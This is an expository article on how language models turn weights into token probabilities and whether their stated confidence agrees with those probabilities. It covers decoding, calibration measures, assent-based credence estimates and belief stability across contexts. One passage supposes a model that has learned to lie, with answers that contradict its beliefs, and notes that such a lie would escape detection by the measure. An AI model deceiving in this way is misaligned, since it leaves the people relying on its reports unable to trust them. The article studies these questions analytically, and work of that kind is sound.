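# Consistency between a language model's stated claims and its token probabilities

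## How a model's weights define probabilities for text

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training sets the network's weights, billions of adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities. A chatbot writes its reply by choosing a token according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again. A model's confidence in a claim can show in the probability it gives the claim or in its wording, as in "I am 80% sure". People who use a chatbot usually see only the wording, while many methods for measuring or altering a model work on the probabilities, so it matters whether the two match.

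Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?", gives the token "Canberra" a probability of 0.7, and replies "The capital is certainly Canberra." *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) proposes that "I am certain that p" is a proper response only if the model's credence in p, the strength of its belief as a number from 0 to 1, is very high. By this rule, the reply overstates if the model's credence is 0.7. But 0.7 is the probability of a token, and whether it can be used as the model's credence depends on where it comes from.

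### From text to a next-token distribution

Software first splits the question into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand entries. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the next steps in a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in an embedding matrix. That row, a vector of thousands of numbers, represents the token as it enters the network.

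A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position by adding to it. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block contains several parallel "heads". Each head assigns attention weights, which sum to 1, to the current position and all earlier ones, then computes a weighted sum of transformed copies of the vectors at those positions. This is the only step that carries information from one position to another, and it makes the vector at the end of the question depend on both "capital" and "Australia". The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original vector. Some researchers interpret this block as a kind of memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns in the input and the second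 stores what to add when a pattern is present.

After the last layer, one vector at the final position summarises the whole text so far. Call it h. An unembedding matrix holds a vector u(v) for every token v in the vocabulary, and the inner product of h and u(v) is a single number, the logit z(v). A logit is a raw score and can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

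P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary.

The exponential makes every score positive and the division makes them sum to 1. The result is the next-token distribution.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the network gives "Canberra" a logit of 5, "Sydney" 4 and "Melbourne" 2. The exponentials of these logits are about 148.4, 54.6 and 7.4, which sum to 210.4. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, which add to 1.01 only because of rounding. Logits of 105, 104 and 102 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Canberra's logit is one unit above Sydney's, so Canberra is e (about 2.7) times as probable.

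The 0.71 comes from contributions across the network rather than being stored in one place. Ferrando and colleagues show that a token's logit can be split into a sum of contributions from each attention head, each feed-forward block and the original embedding, because every block adds its output to the running vector and the unembedding step is linear. A rescaling step before the unembedding complicates the sum slightly. Softmax then computes each token's probability from the logits of all the tokens, so a change to the weights that affects only Sydney's logit still changes Canberra's probability.

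### What training fits the probabilities to

Pre-training is the first and longest stage, in which the network learns to predict the next token throughout a very large body of text. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty. The network predicts each token from the actual earlier tokens rather than from its own predictions, a procedure called teacher forcing.

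The penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies of the next token. If a certain word follows 45% of the time in texts that resemble a given context, the network does best by giving that word a probability of 0.45. This makes it awkward to read the 0.7 as a belief. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), Aboulalaâ points out that no term in the training objective refers to the world, and that a token probability of 0.7 is an estimated token frequency, not a degree of belief in a proposition. Suppose that people often mistake Sydney for the capital, and that "Sydney" follows questions like ours a quarter of the time in the training text. A probability of 0.26 for Sydney is then an accurate estimate of how people write and need not reflect any doubt about geography.

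Post-training is any further training after that stage, whether on example answers, human preferences between answers, or rewards. In one common form, training raises the average reward of the model's replies, while a penalty of strength β discourages drift from the starting model. Aboulalaâ gives the closed-form solution, which multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward, and rescales the products to sum to 1. For a one-token reply, this amounts to adding r/β to the logit. If Canberra gets one unit more reward than the other candidates and β is 1, its probability rises from 0.71 to 0.87. The new probability reflects both the corpus and the reward, so it no longer estimates how often the word follows in the corpus.

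Hofweber and colleagues think the difference between pre-training and post-training determines whether a model has beliefs. On their view, a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. The internal states of a model that has only been pre-trained succeed or fail by how well they help predict text. A false state that predicts well is therefore not defective, so these states are not beliefs, even if they represent the world. The researchers argue that post-training can change this when raters reward truthfulness, because truth then becomes part of what the states are for. They acknowledge that raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false. A number that rises and falls with how firmly a model sticks to a claim could still be useful as a credence, whether or not the state behind it is a belief.

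### The probability of a whole answer

Replies usually run to more than one token. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a sequence as a product, in which each factor is the probability of one token given the question and all the tokens before it:

P(w1, w2, …, wn | question) = P(w1 | question) × P(w2 | question, w1) × … × P(wn | question, w1, …, wn−1).

The model computes the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole text. It can therefore assign a probability to any text without storing one for each. Aboulalaâ notes that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 texts of a hundred tokens.

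The reply from the opening might have these token probabilities, which are invented but plausible: 0.8 for "The", 0.9 for "capital", 0.95 for "is", 0.03 for "certainly" and 0.75 for "Canberra". Their product is about 0.015. Without the adverb, "Canberra" follows "is" directly at 0.7, and the product is about 0.48. Both sentences make the same claim about Australia, yet the second is about thirty times as probable, nearly all because an adverb is rare in that position. The probability of a sentence is therefore a poor measure of the probability of its claim, and a long or unusual phrasing can have a very low probability without any doubt about the facts. The 0.03 for "certainly" measures how likely that word is at that point, not how certain the claim is. The 0.75 is the probability of "Canberra" after text that already contains "certainly", which may differ from its probability without that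 word.

Computing the product of token probabilities for a fixed text takes a single run of the network, because all the tokens are known in advance and the network can process every position at once. Generating a text takes one run per token, because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next. An early token that sends the reply in an odd direction affects everything after it, and scoring a fixed answer doesn't measure this effect.

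### Decoding: from probabilities to words

The network outputs a probability distribution over tokens, and a separate sampling function picks a token from it. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, therefore treats a language model as a probability distribution paired with a sampling function. Changing the sampling function can change the text even when the weights stay the same.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. In the example it outputs "Canberra" every time, and it would do the same if the probabilities were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It also chooses each token without accounting for the probabilities of later tokens. Suppose a model starts its reply with "The" with probability 0.6 or "Canberra" with probability 0.4. After "The", the best continuation has probability 0.5, for a total of 0.30. After "Canberra", the reply ends at once with probability 0.95, for a total of 0.38.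 Greedy decoding picks "The" and so produces the less probable reply.

Plain sampling draws each token at random with the probabilities the network supplies, so about seven replies in ten name Canberra. Sampling every token this way gives an exact draw from the distribution over whole texts, and Aboulalaâ recommends it for studying that distribution. It works badly for producing readable prose. A real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability, and together they may hold around 3% of the total, by Aboulalaâ's figure. The chance of drawing none of them in 500 tokens is 0.97^500, which is practically zero, and the text has to continue from any that are drawn.

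Before drawing a token, the program adjusts the distribution by dividing every logit by the temperature, T, and then applying softmax. At T = 0.5, the logits 5, 4 and 2 become 10, 8 and 4, and the probabilities become about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and as T approaches 0 the result approaches greedy decoding. Temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability. There seems to be no principled way to choose T. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes the usual practice as ad hoc experimentation for each application.

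Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales those it kept. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* after comparing decoding methods on GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model of that year. Searching for the most probable text produced repetitive loops, while text from plain sampling became incoherent. With p = 0.9 in the example, top-p sampling keeps Canberra and Sydney and drops Melbourne, because Canberra alone has a probability of 0.71 and the two together reach 0.96. With p = 0.7, only Canberra remains, so the method gives the same result as greedy decoding. The set grows when many continuations are plausible and shrinks when few are, which is an advantage over top-k sampling, where the number of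 tokens is fixed at k. It was unclear for some years why such a crude cutoff works so well. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of language.

| Token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Greedy |
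|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 5 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Sydney | 4 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Melbourne | 2 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

All five columns of probabilities come from the same three logits. Researchers normally use "token probabilities" to mean the T = 1 column, before any reshaping. Users of commercial chatbots often cannot tell which settings produced a reply. Aboulalaâ writes, without citing a source, that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose these products' settings, and that several frontier models now allow no changes to the default sampling settings.

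In theory, fixed weights and a fixed text give fixed logits, but computers round, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how this order changes when a server processes a prompt together with others, so that even greedy decoding can yield different text for the same prompt. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times each on four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities changed noticeably only between about 0.1 and 0.9. This is because a small change in the logit of a token with probability p changes that probability by p(1 − p) times as much, a factor of 0.21 at p = 0.7 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. Greedy output changes when the two leading tokens are nearly tied, and *Understanding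 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that using 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit removes almost all of the variation. Canberra leads Sydney by a full logit, so rounding is very unlikely to change the answer here, although the third decimal of a token probability is not very reliable.

### What it would mean for a claim and a distribution to agree

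In one sense a model's claims always agree with its probabilities, because the program samples the claims from those probabilities. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so softmax gives every token some probability, and a model under plain sampling can produce any text. "The capital is certainly Melbourne" comes from the same distribution as the correct reply, only less often. Agreement in this sense is not a useful test, because every possible output would pass. Three other questions about agreement could each be answered yes or no.

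A single answer may hide a wide spread of probabilities. "Canberra" looks the same whether its probability was 0.99 or 0.36. Simmons gives the example of a model that should imitate a fair coin but assigns 0.51 to "Heads" and 0.49 to "Tails". With greedy decoding, it outputs "Heads" every time. He measures this mismatch with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. The distance between the greedy output and a fair coin is ½(|1 − 0.5| + |0 − 0.5|) = 0.5. When Simmons sampled from the two tokens instead, he measured about 0.011, close to the 0.01 that the model's unequal probabilities alone would produce. In the Canberra example, treating the greedy output as the model's full distribution gives an error of about 0.29 by the same measure.

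Stated confidence, the certainty that a model expresses in words or numbers about its own answer, may also differ from token confidence, a score computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For example, a model may write "certainly" about an answer with a token confidence of 0.7. The forward pass does not force the two to match. When a model writes "I am 80% sure", the "80" is another token with its own logit, and the network might give "80" a probability of 0.4 and "90" a probability of 0.35. The network cannot copy the probability that "Canberra" had a few tokens earlier, because that number does not appear in the text. Its internal vectors may carry related information, and it may have learned in training to use it, but this has to be tested by experiment. Hofweber and colleagues treat a match between the two kinds of confidence as a norm for rational thinkers and leave open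 whether current models meet it.

The probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. An open question about Australia's capital gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7. The question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" has "Yes" and "No" as its natural continuations, and the probability of "Yes", which Hofweber and colleagues propose to use in defining a credence, might be 0.95. For "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", the probability of "Yes" might be 0.4. These three numbers cannot all be correct measures of how strongly the model holds the same set of claims. Australia has one capital, so credences in Canberra and Sydney should not add up to 1.35. Because the numbers change with the form of the question, they seem to reflect the question more than a credence.

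The word "certainly" in the opening reply is too strong if 0.7 is the model's credence. If 0.7 partly reflects alternative wordings or mistakes by the people who wrote the training text, the credence may be higher, and "certainly" may be fair.

### Consistency, calibration and truth

Consistency here means that a model's stated claims agree with its token probabilities, whether or not the claims are correct. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. If it gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 and writes "I am 95% sure that it is Sydney", it is consistent but wrong. If it
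instead gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and writes "The capital is certainly Canberra", the answer is correct, but the stated certainty appears inconsistent with the probability.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the rate of correct answers, so assessing it takes many answers. Of the answers a calibrated model gives with confidence 0.7, 70% are correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with a token confidence of 0.9 and the words "I am 90% sure", and gets 60 right. The model is consistent, because its stated confidence exactly matches its token confidence, but it is badly calibrated, because only 60% of its answers are correct.

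A claim about a model's confidence has to specify the event it concerns. Pre-training pushes a model toward calibration on the event "this token comes next", but Aboulalaâ stresses that this implies nothing about calibration on the event "this assertion is true". He cites a theorem by Kalai and Vempala that a model with well-calibrated predictions of text must produce false statements at a rate on the order of the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data, however good that data is. He adds that post-training tends to damage even the calibration on tokens.

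The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (size of group / number of answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|.

The model with 60 correct answers at confidence 0.9 has a single group and an ECE of 0.3.

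ECE does not measure how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Dividing every confidence by ten ruins the calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

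A model's token confidence and stated confidence can disagree even when both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and writes "I am 70% sure" after each one. On 50 of them its token confidence is 0.9 and it gets 45 right. On the other 50 its token confidence is 0.5 and it gets 25 right. Token confidence has an ECE of 0, and so does stated confidence, because 70 of the 100 answers are correct. But the two differ by 0.2 on every question. Their AUROCs also differ, at about 0.74 for token confidence and exactly 0.5 for stated confidence, because the stated confidence never changes.

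## Reading a belief from token probabilities

Checking a model's stated confidence against its beliefs requires a number for each belief. The content of a belief is a proposition, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but a model assigns probabilities to tokens and strings of tokens. Many strings can express this proposition ("Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra"), so the probability of any one string is not by itself a credence in the proposition.

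### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and measuring the probability it assigns to assent. Because the question contains the proposition, the model can answer with a single word. They call this link between token probabilities and propositions the Minimal Assent Connection (MAC). It applies to any proposition, since any p fits into the question, and it requires no change to the model.

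Suppose p is the proposition that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50, and other forms of assent, such as "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more", a total of 0.10. "No" gets 0.20. The remaining 0.20 goes to replies that neither assent nor dissent, such as "an AI model should not comment on this".

The simplest definition would equate the credence with the probability of "yes", which is 0.50. This is too low, because a model that replies "indeed" also assents. The second attempt adds up the probabilities of all assent sequences, a set called AS:

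as(p) = Σ P(s | Is it the case that p?), where the sum runs over all s in AS.

This gives 0.60, which is still too low. A fifth of the probability goes to evasions, and an evasion is no sign of disbelief. The final definition therefore compares assent only with dissent. With ds(p) as the same sum over dissent sequences such as "no" and "never",

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)) = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

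A simpler version, the Yes-No approximation, counts only "yes" and "no" and gives 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71. How closely it matches the full definition has to be tested for each model. One could also instruct the model to reply only with "yes" or "no", but this changes the prompt, and Hofweber and colleagues prefer to leave the question unchanged.

Writing out the full sets takes some care, because one reply can be the start of another. The probability of "yes" already includes the probability of "yes, indeed", so adding the two counts some replies twice. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, handles a similar problem by multiplying each candidate's probability by a stop factor, the probability that the reply ends after the candidate. A reply of "17" then does not also count toward "1".

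Hofweber and colleagues leave phrases like "I am sure that p" out of AS, even though they clearly express assent. Counting them would make it harder to tell whether a model follows the norm that stated certainty should match credence. A model that used "I am sure" too freely would raise its own credence and look less overconfident than it is. Leaving these phrases out lowers the credence slightly. If half of the 0.20 for other replies were "I am sure it is", counting them would raise the credence from 0.75 to 0.78.

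The definition covers only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, the belief shown in a model's answers to questions. If a model had learned to lie, its answers would contradict what it believes, and MAC would record the lie instead of the belief. Detecting this would require an account of the model's beliefs that doesn't depend on its text, and Hofweber and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can give one.

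The division in the last step also discards the total probability of assent and dissent. The credence is 0.75 whether the model assents with probability 0.60 and dissents with 0.20, or assents with 0.0006 and dissents with 0.0002. In the second case, the model almost always writes something else. For choices from a range of 30 numbers, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* reports that the total probability of all valid replies ranged from 0.211 to nearly 1 across the post-trained setups kept for this analysis. In one setup with Mistral-7B-Instruct, the total stayed below 0.0001.

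### Other measures, and what they need

The most direct alternative is answer likelihood, the product of the token probabilities of one written answer. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats this quantity and a probability that the model prints as text as separate channels. Answer likelihood depends on length and phrasing, and it leaves out every other wording of the same claim. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 finding that generic strings take up probability and leave the intended answers in a poorly calibrated tail of the distribution.

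Length-normalised likelihood takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that length alone doesn't lower the score. The geometric mean is 0.83 for "The capital is Canberra" and 0.43 with "certainly" added, so the earlier thirtyfold gap shrinks to a factor of about two. However, padding can raise the score of a less probable answer. "Sydney" at 0.26, followed by six tokens at 0.98 each, has a geometric mean of 0.81, which is higher than the 0.71 for "Canberra" alone. The score may still be useful for ranking answers, but it is not the probability of any event.

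Sampling agreement comes closer than answer likelihood to measuring belief in a proposition, because it counts every wording of an answer. The researcher asks the same question many times, groups the replies by meaning and takes the share of replies in each group. If 14 of 20 replies name Canberra, in whatever words, the credence is 0.70. With more samples, this share approaches the total probability of all the wordings. A person or another model has to decide which replies mean the same thing, and grouping mistakes make the credence wrong. Small samples are also noisy. For a true share of 0.70, the standard error is about 0.10 with 20 replies and 0.05 with 100, and a claim with a probability of 0.01 will probably not appear in 20 replies. The shares also depend on the sampling temperature.

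Sampling agreement and MAC measure different behaviour. In an open question about Australia's capital, the model divides probability among answers such as Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, while in MAC it judges one proposition in isolation. The two measures can give different results, which is one form of the generator-validator gap.

Sampling agreement needs only text, so it works even when a provider hides the token probabilities. *When to Trust Context* (2025) uses it as a proxy for the confidence of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two large Llama models. The same study planted wrong answers in the context and found that models adopted them more readily when their knowledge of the answer was weaker. This fits Hofweber and colleagues' account of credence, in which stronger beliefs are harder to give up. A researcher can also estimate MAC by sampling. If a hundred replies to "Is it the case that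 p?" contain 60 assents and 20 dissents, the credence is 0.75. Calculating answer likelihood requires the token probabilities, whether or not it is corrected for length.

Providers differ in which token probabilities they expose. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, reports that OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o returned the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, while Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did not support this. Newer models have since succeeded all of these, so current interfaces may differ. Twenty tokens are enough for the Yes-No approximation if they include both "yes" and "no", but they cover only part of the full assent set. Researchers can get the whole distribution from models they run locally.

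### First-token scores and written answers

Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions and take the option letter that is most probable as the first token of the reply. This is cheap, but a chat model may not start its reply with a letter. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared this first-token answer with the option that the model went on to choose in its text. They ran six chat models with greedy decoding on survey questions about public issues and on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. On MMLU the prompt asked for a single letter, with these results:

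| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy of text | Accuracy of first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

On the survey questions, the mismatch for Llama 2 7B reached 66.2%. Refusals caused much but not all of this. Changing the prompt could also affect the first-token choice much more than the written one. For Llama 2 70B, the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time when the instructions contained a sample ending in "Answer: C", compared with 32.1% when the prompt only told the model to start with a letter. The written choices remained more evenly spread across the options.

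These mismatches don't show that a model believes C and writes A, because under greedy decoding the written answer also comes from the model's probabilities, at a later position. At the first position, most of the probability may be on opening words such as "Sure" and "The", and the first-token method compares only what remains for the answer letters. Even when the most likely first token is a letter, it can be something other than the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article. Its remedy is prefilling, in which the researcher writes the start of the reply and reads the probabilities for the next token.

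In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether first-token or written answers are more stable when a question is altered. They added typos, swapped words and reordered the options, then measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if the answer never changes. With reordered options, Gemma 7B's entropy was 0.87 for first-token answers and 0.56 for written ones, and its mismatch rate between the two was 56.8%. For Mistral 7B, which had a mismatch rate of 10.2%, both entropies were 0.52. Llama 2 and Gemma usually put the option letter in a later token, but reading that token instead of the first helped only slightly.

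Newer models follow instructions better, but Guo and colleagues found a case where following instructions causes the problem. Their prompt contains a short note about a passage and a multiple-choice question about the same passage, including the question's own instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asks how many of 100 readers who see only the note would answer correctly, and allows the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the most probable first token was an answer letter in 118 of 120 cases. In the example they print, the model first answers the quoted question with "A", then gives its forecast, "50", on the next line.

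The five permitted numbers had a median total probability of about 10^-15 at the first position, but the scoring method still rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1 and returned a forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, forecasts read at that position predicted whether the reader would be right with an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance. Prefilling the response with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUROC to 0.62.

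A second experiment by Guo and colleagues is more directly relevant to MAC. The software library lm-polygraph computes a confidence score by giving the model a question and the model's answer, asking whether the answer is true, and measuring the probability of the token "True". On the same three models, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 1.2 × 10^-10 on MMLU and 5.1 × 10^-8 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The probability of "True" alone separated right from wrong answers no better than chance on MMLU and worse than chance on TriviaQA. Dividing it by the combined probability of "True" and "False" at the same position gave AUROCs of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on TriviaQA.

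This somewhat supports the ratio in the final step of MAC, since the analogue of the first definition failed where the analogue of the last one worked. But the forecasts were also rescaled, and they stayed at chance. A tiny total therefore suggests that the model is about to write something else. Only a comparison with a known target can show whether the ratio is still informative.

### Reasoning before the answer

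Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes the first token even less informative. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B-it, a post-trained model, gives the most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth most likely about 0.0000003. Forcing the model to start with less likely tokens barely changed how often it solved school mathematics problems. Before post-training, the first-token probabilities were less extreme, yet correctness fell from 70% with the most likely token to 55% with the twentieth.

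The probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning that precedes it. Write Q for the question, r for a reasoning text and A for an answer. Then

P(A | Q) = Σ P(r | Q) × P(A | Q, r), where the sum runs over all possible reasoning texts.

Before the model has written anything, its credence in A is thus an average over all the reasoning it might write. Suppose that in 7 of 10 runs the model reasons its way to A and then gives A a probability of 0.99, while in the other 3 it argues for a different answer and gives A only 0.01. The average is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. A single run that reaches A shows 0.99, which mostly measures whether the model's last line agrees with its earlier reasoning and leaves out the chance that it would have argued for a different answer.

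A researcher can't sum over all possible reasoning texts and has to sample them instead. With ten runs, the standard error in this example is about 0.14. Counting final answers gives almost the same result as averaging the probabilities, because each run ends with a probability near 0 or 1. If some runs ended at 0.6, averaging would use information that counting discards.

Both 0.70 and 0.99 are reasonable credences, since 0.70 is the model's credence given only the question and 0.99 is its credence given the question and one particular piece of reasoning. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied this by letting a model reason for a while, then splitting the run into branches and eliciting beliefs separately in each. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning, and they conclude that it is sometimes useful to distinguish the beliefs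 of an instance, meaning a model with a given text in its context, from those of the base model.

The same kind of average applies when the earlier text consists of answers rather than reasoning. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer one multiple-choice question repeatedly within a single text, and computed the options' probabilities at each step. A coherent reasoner learns nothing about the world from its own guesses, so the credence it expects to have later should equal the one it has now. This is called the martingale property. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, so the model's credence depended on how often it had already answered, even though it had no new evidence. Adding a few separately sampled answers to the prompt removed much of the drift. Kim and colleagues suggest, as an intuition,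 that a list of past answers gives the model a summary of its own uncertainty. They also note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient.

### Credences in a growing context

In a long conversation, other people also add material to the context. A change in the model's credence is then not in itself a fault, since good evidence should change a belief, but it is hard to tell a sensible revision from an arbitrary one. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions in which any option the model picks is correct. The model's skill at the task therefore cannot affect the result, and they can check whether the model still holds the belief it held before the context grew.

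Tsujimura and colleagues found that further pre-training on code and mathematics made models more consistent, but larger size alone did not. But the models with that extra training also made more logical errors. The researchers take this to mean that consistent beliefs and superficial consistency do not necessarily occur together. A test that checks only for contradictions in the text could therefore rank models differently from a test of their beliefs.

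Other studies measure how far beliefs move without using a design of this kind. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and queries about safety. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political issues after it read texts from the opposing side. These texts may have contained good arguments, so the figures show that the beliefs move easily, but not that they are incoherent. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that placing a model's own earlier answer in its context affected the consistency of its opinions. This effect is harder to justify because the answer contained nothing new.

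The size of such shifts seems to be informative. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) added on-topic but neutral material to prompts for 26 models on six benchmarks, and found that answers that shifted less were more often correct. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes scoring the stability of each belief p separately. Among all statements x that the model does not disbelieve, the score is the share for which P(p | x), the credence in p given x, stays above the threshold for belief. If it stays above the threshold for 150 of 200 such statements, the stability of p is 0.75. Two propositions could both have a credence of 0.9 but very different stability, and a single reading from MAC would not show the difference.

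### Whether the numbers are beliefs

MAC yields a number for any model that can continue a text, including one with no beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues compare such a model with a dictionary or animal tracks in snow, which people can learn from but which don't believe anything. On their view, post-training that rewards truthfulness can turn a model's states into beliefs. A camera that ties those states to the world might also do this, as might training text that developers deliberately select for its truth, but not text that just happens to be mostly true. Their account assumes, without argument, that a model's internal states represent the world.

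Token probabilities might also reflect the beliefs of the writers a model imitates, rather than beliefs of its own. Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a model trained on the writing of many people can infer from a text what kind of author probably produced it, including that author's beliefs and goals, and continue the text as that author would. Suppose, on this view, that 70% of the people who might have written a given passage are certain that Australia's capital is Canberra, and 30% are certain that it is Sydney. The model then gives Canberra a probability of 0.7, although none of these writers has a credence of 0.7. If an earlier sentence marks the writer as an Australian geographer, the probability may jump to 0.99 because the model has more information about the writer, even though it has no new information about Australia.

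Post-training complicates this picture because it pushes a model toward one character, the assistant, whose answers may be fairly uniform. Smolin and Wilder list the base model, the single instance and the persona as candidates for the holder of a belief, but do not claim to settle which it is. They test whether it helps to attribute beliefs at all. They start from the philosophical position that a system has beliefs if assuming it has them predicts its behavior well enough.

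The researchers gave each model 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 different outputs, some of them probabilities and others decisions or responses to bets. Their statistical model assumes that the language model has one hidden degree of belief for each case, between 0 and 1, and that a higher degree of belief makes a "yes" decision more likely. They inferred this number from the probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, then inferred it from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers.

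For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time and explained 60 to 90% of the variance. Weaker models did much worse. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. The method uses only written replies, so it also works where a provider hides the token probabilities.

This is fairly good evidence that "credence" is a useful summary of how capable models respond to uncertain yes-or-no questions. It doesn't settle which philosophical view is right, because a stable simulated character would produce the same pattern, and predictability does not show that a state aims at truth. The predictive sense may be enough for comparing stated and internal confidence, as long as the comparison stays within one persona and one context.

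### The coherence norm

If the numbers are credences, they should fit together. The simplest requirement is

cr(p) + cr(not-p) = 1.

MAC does not guarantee that a model's credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1. Within one question, the shares of assent and dissent sum to 1 because each is divided by their total, but "Is it the case that Canberra is not the capital of Australia?" is a separate prompt with its own probabilities. The original question could give a credence of 0.75 and the negated one 0.40, for a sum of 1.15. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave the requirement out of their definition and treat it as a norm of rationality, so a model that violates it still has credences, but they are irrational.

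They support the norm with an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. Inaccuracy here is the Brier score, the sum of squared distances between credences and truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Credences of 0.75 in p and 0.40 in not-p score 0.25² + 0.40² = 0.2225 if p is true and 0.75² + 0.60² = 0.9225 if p is false. Subtracting 0.075 from each credence gives 0.675 and 0.325, which sum to 1, and lowers the scores to 0.2113 and 0.9113. The coherent pair is closer to the truth whether p is true or false, so anyone who aims at truth has a reason to prefer it. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the truth values are.

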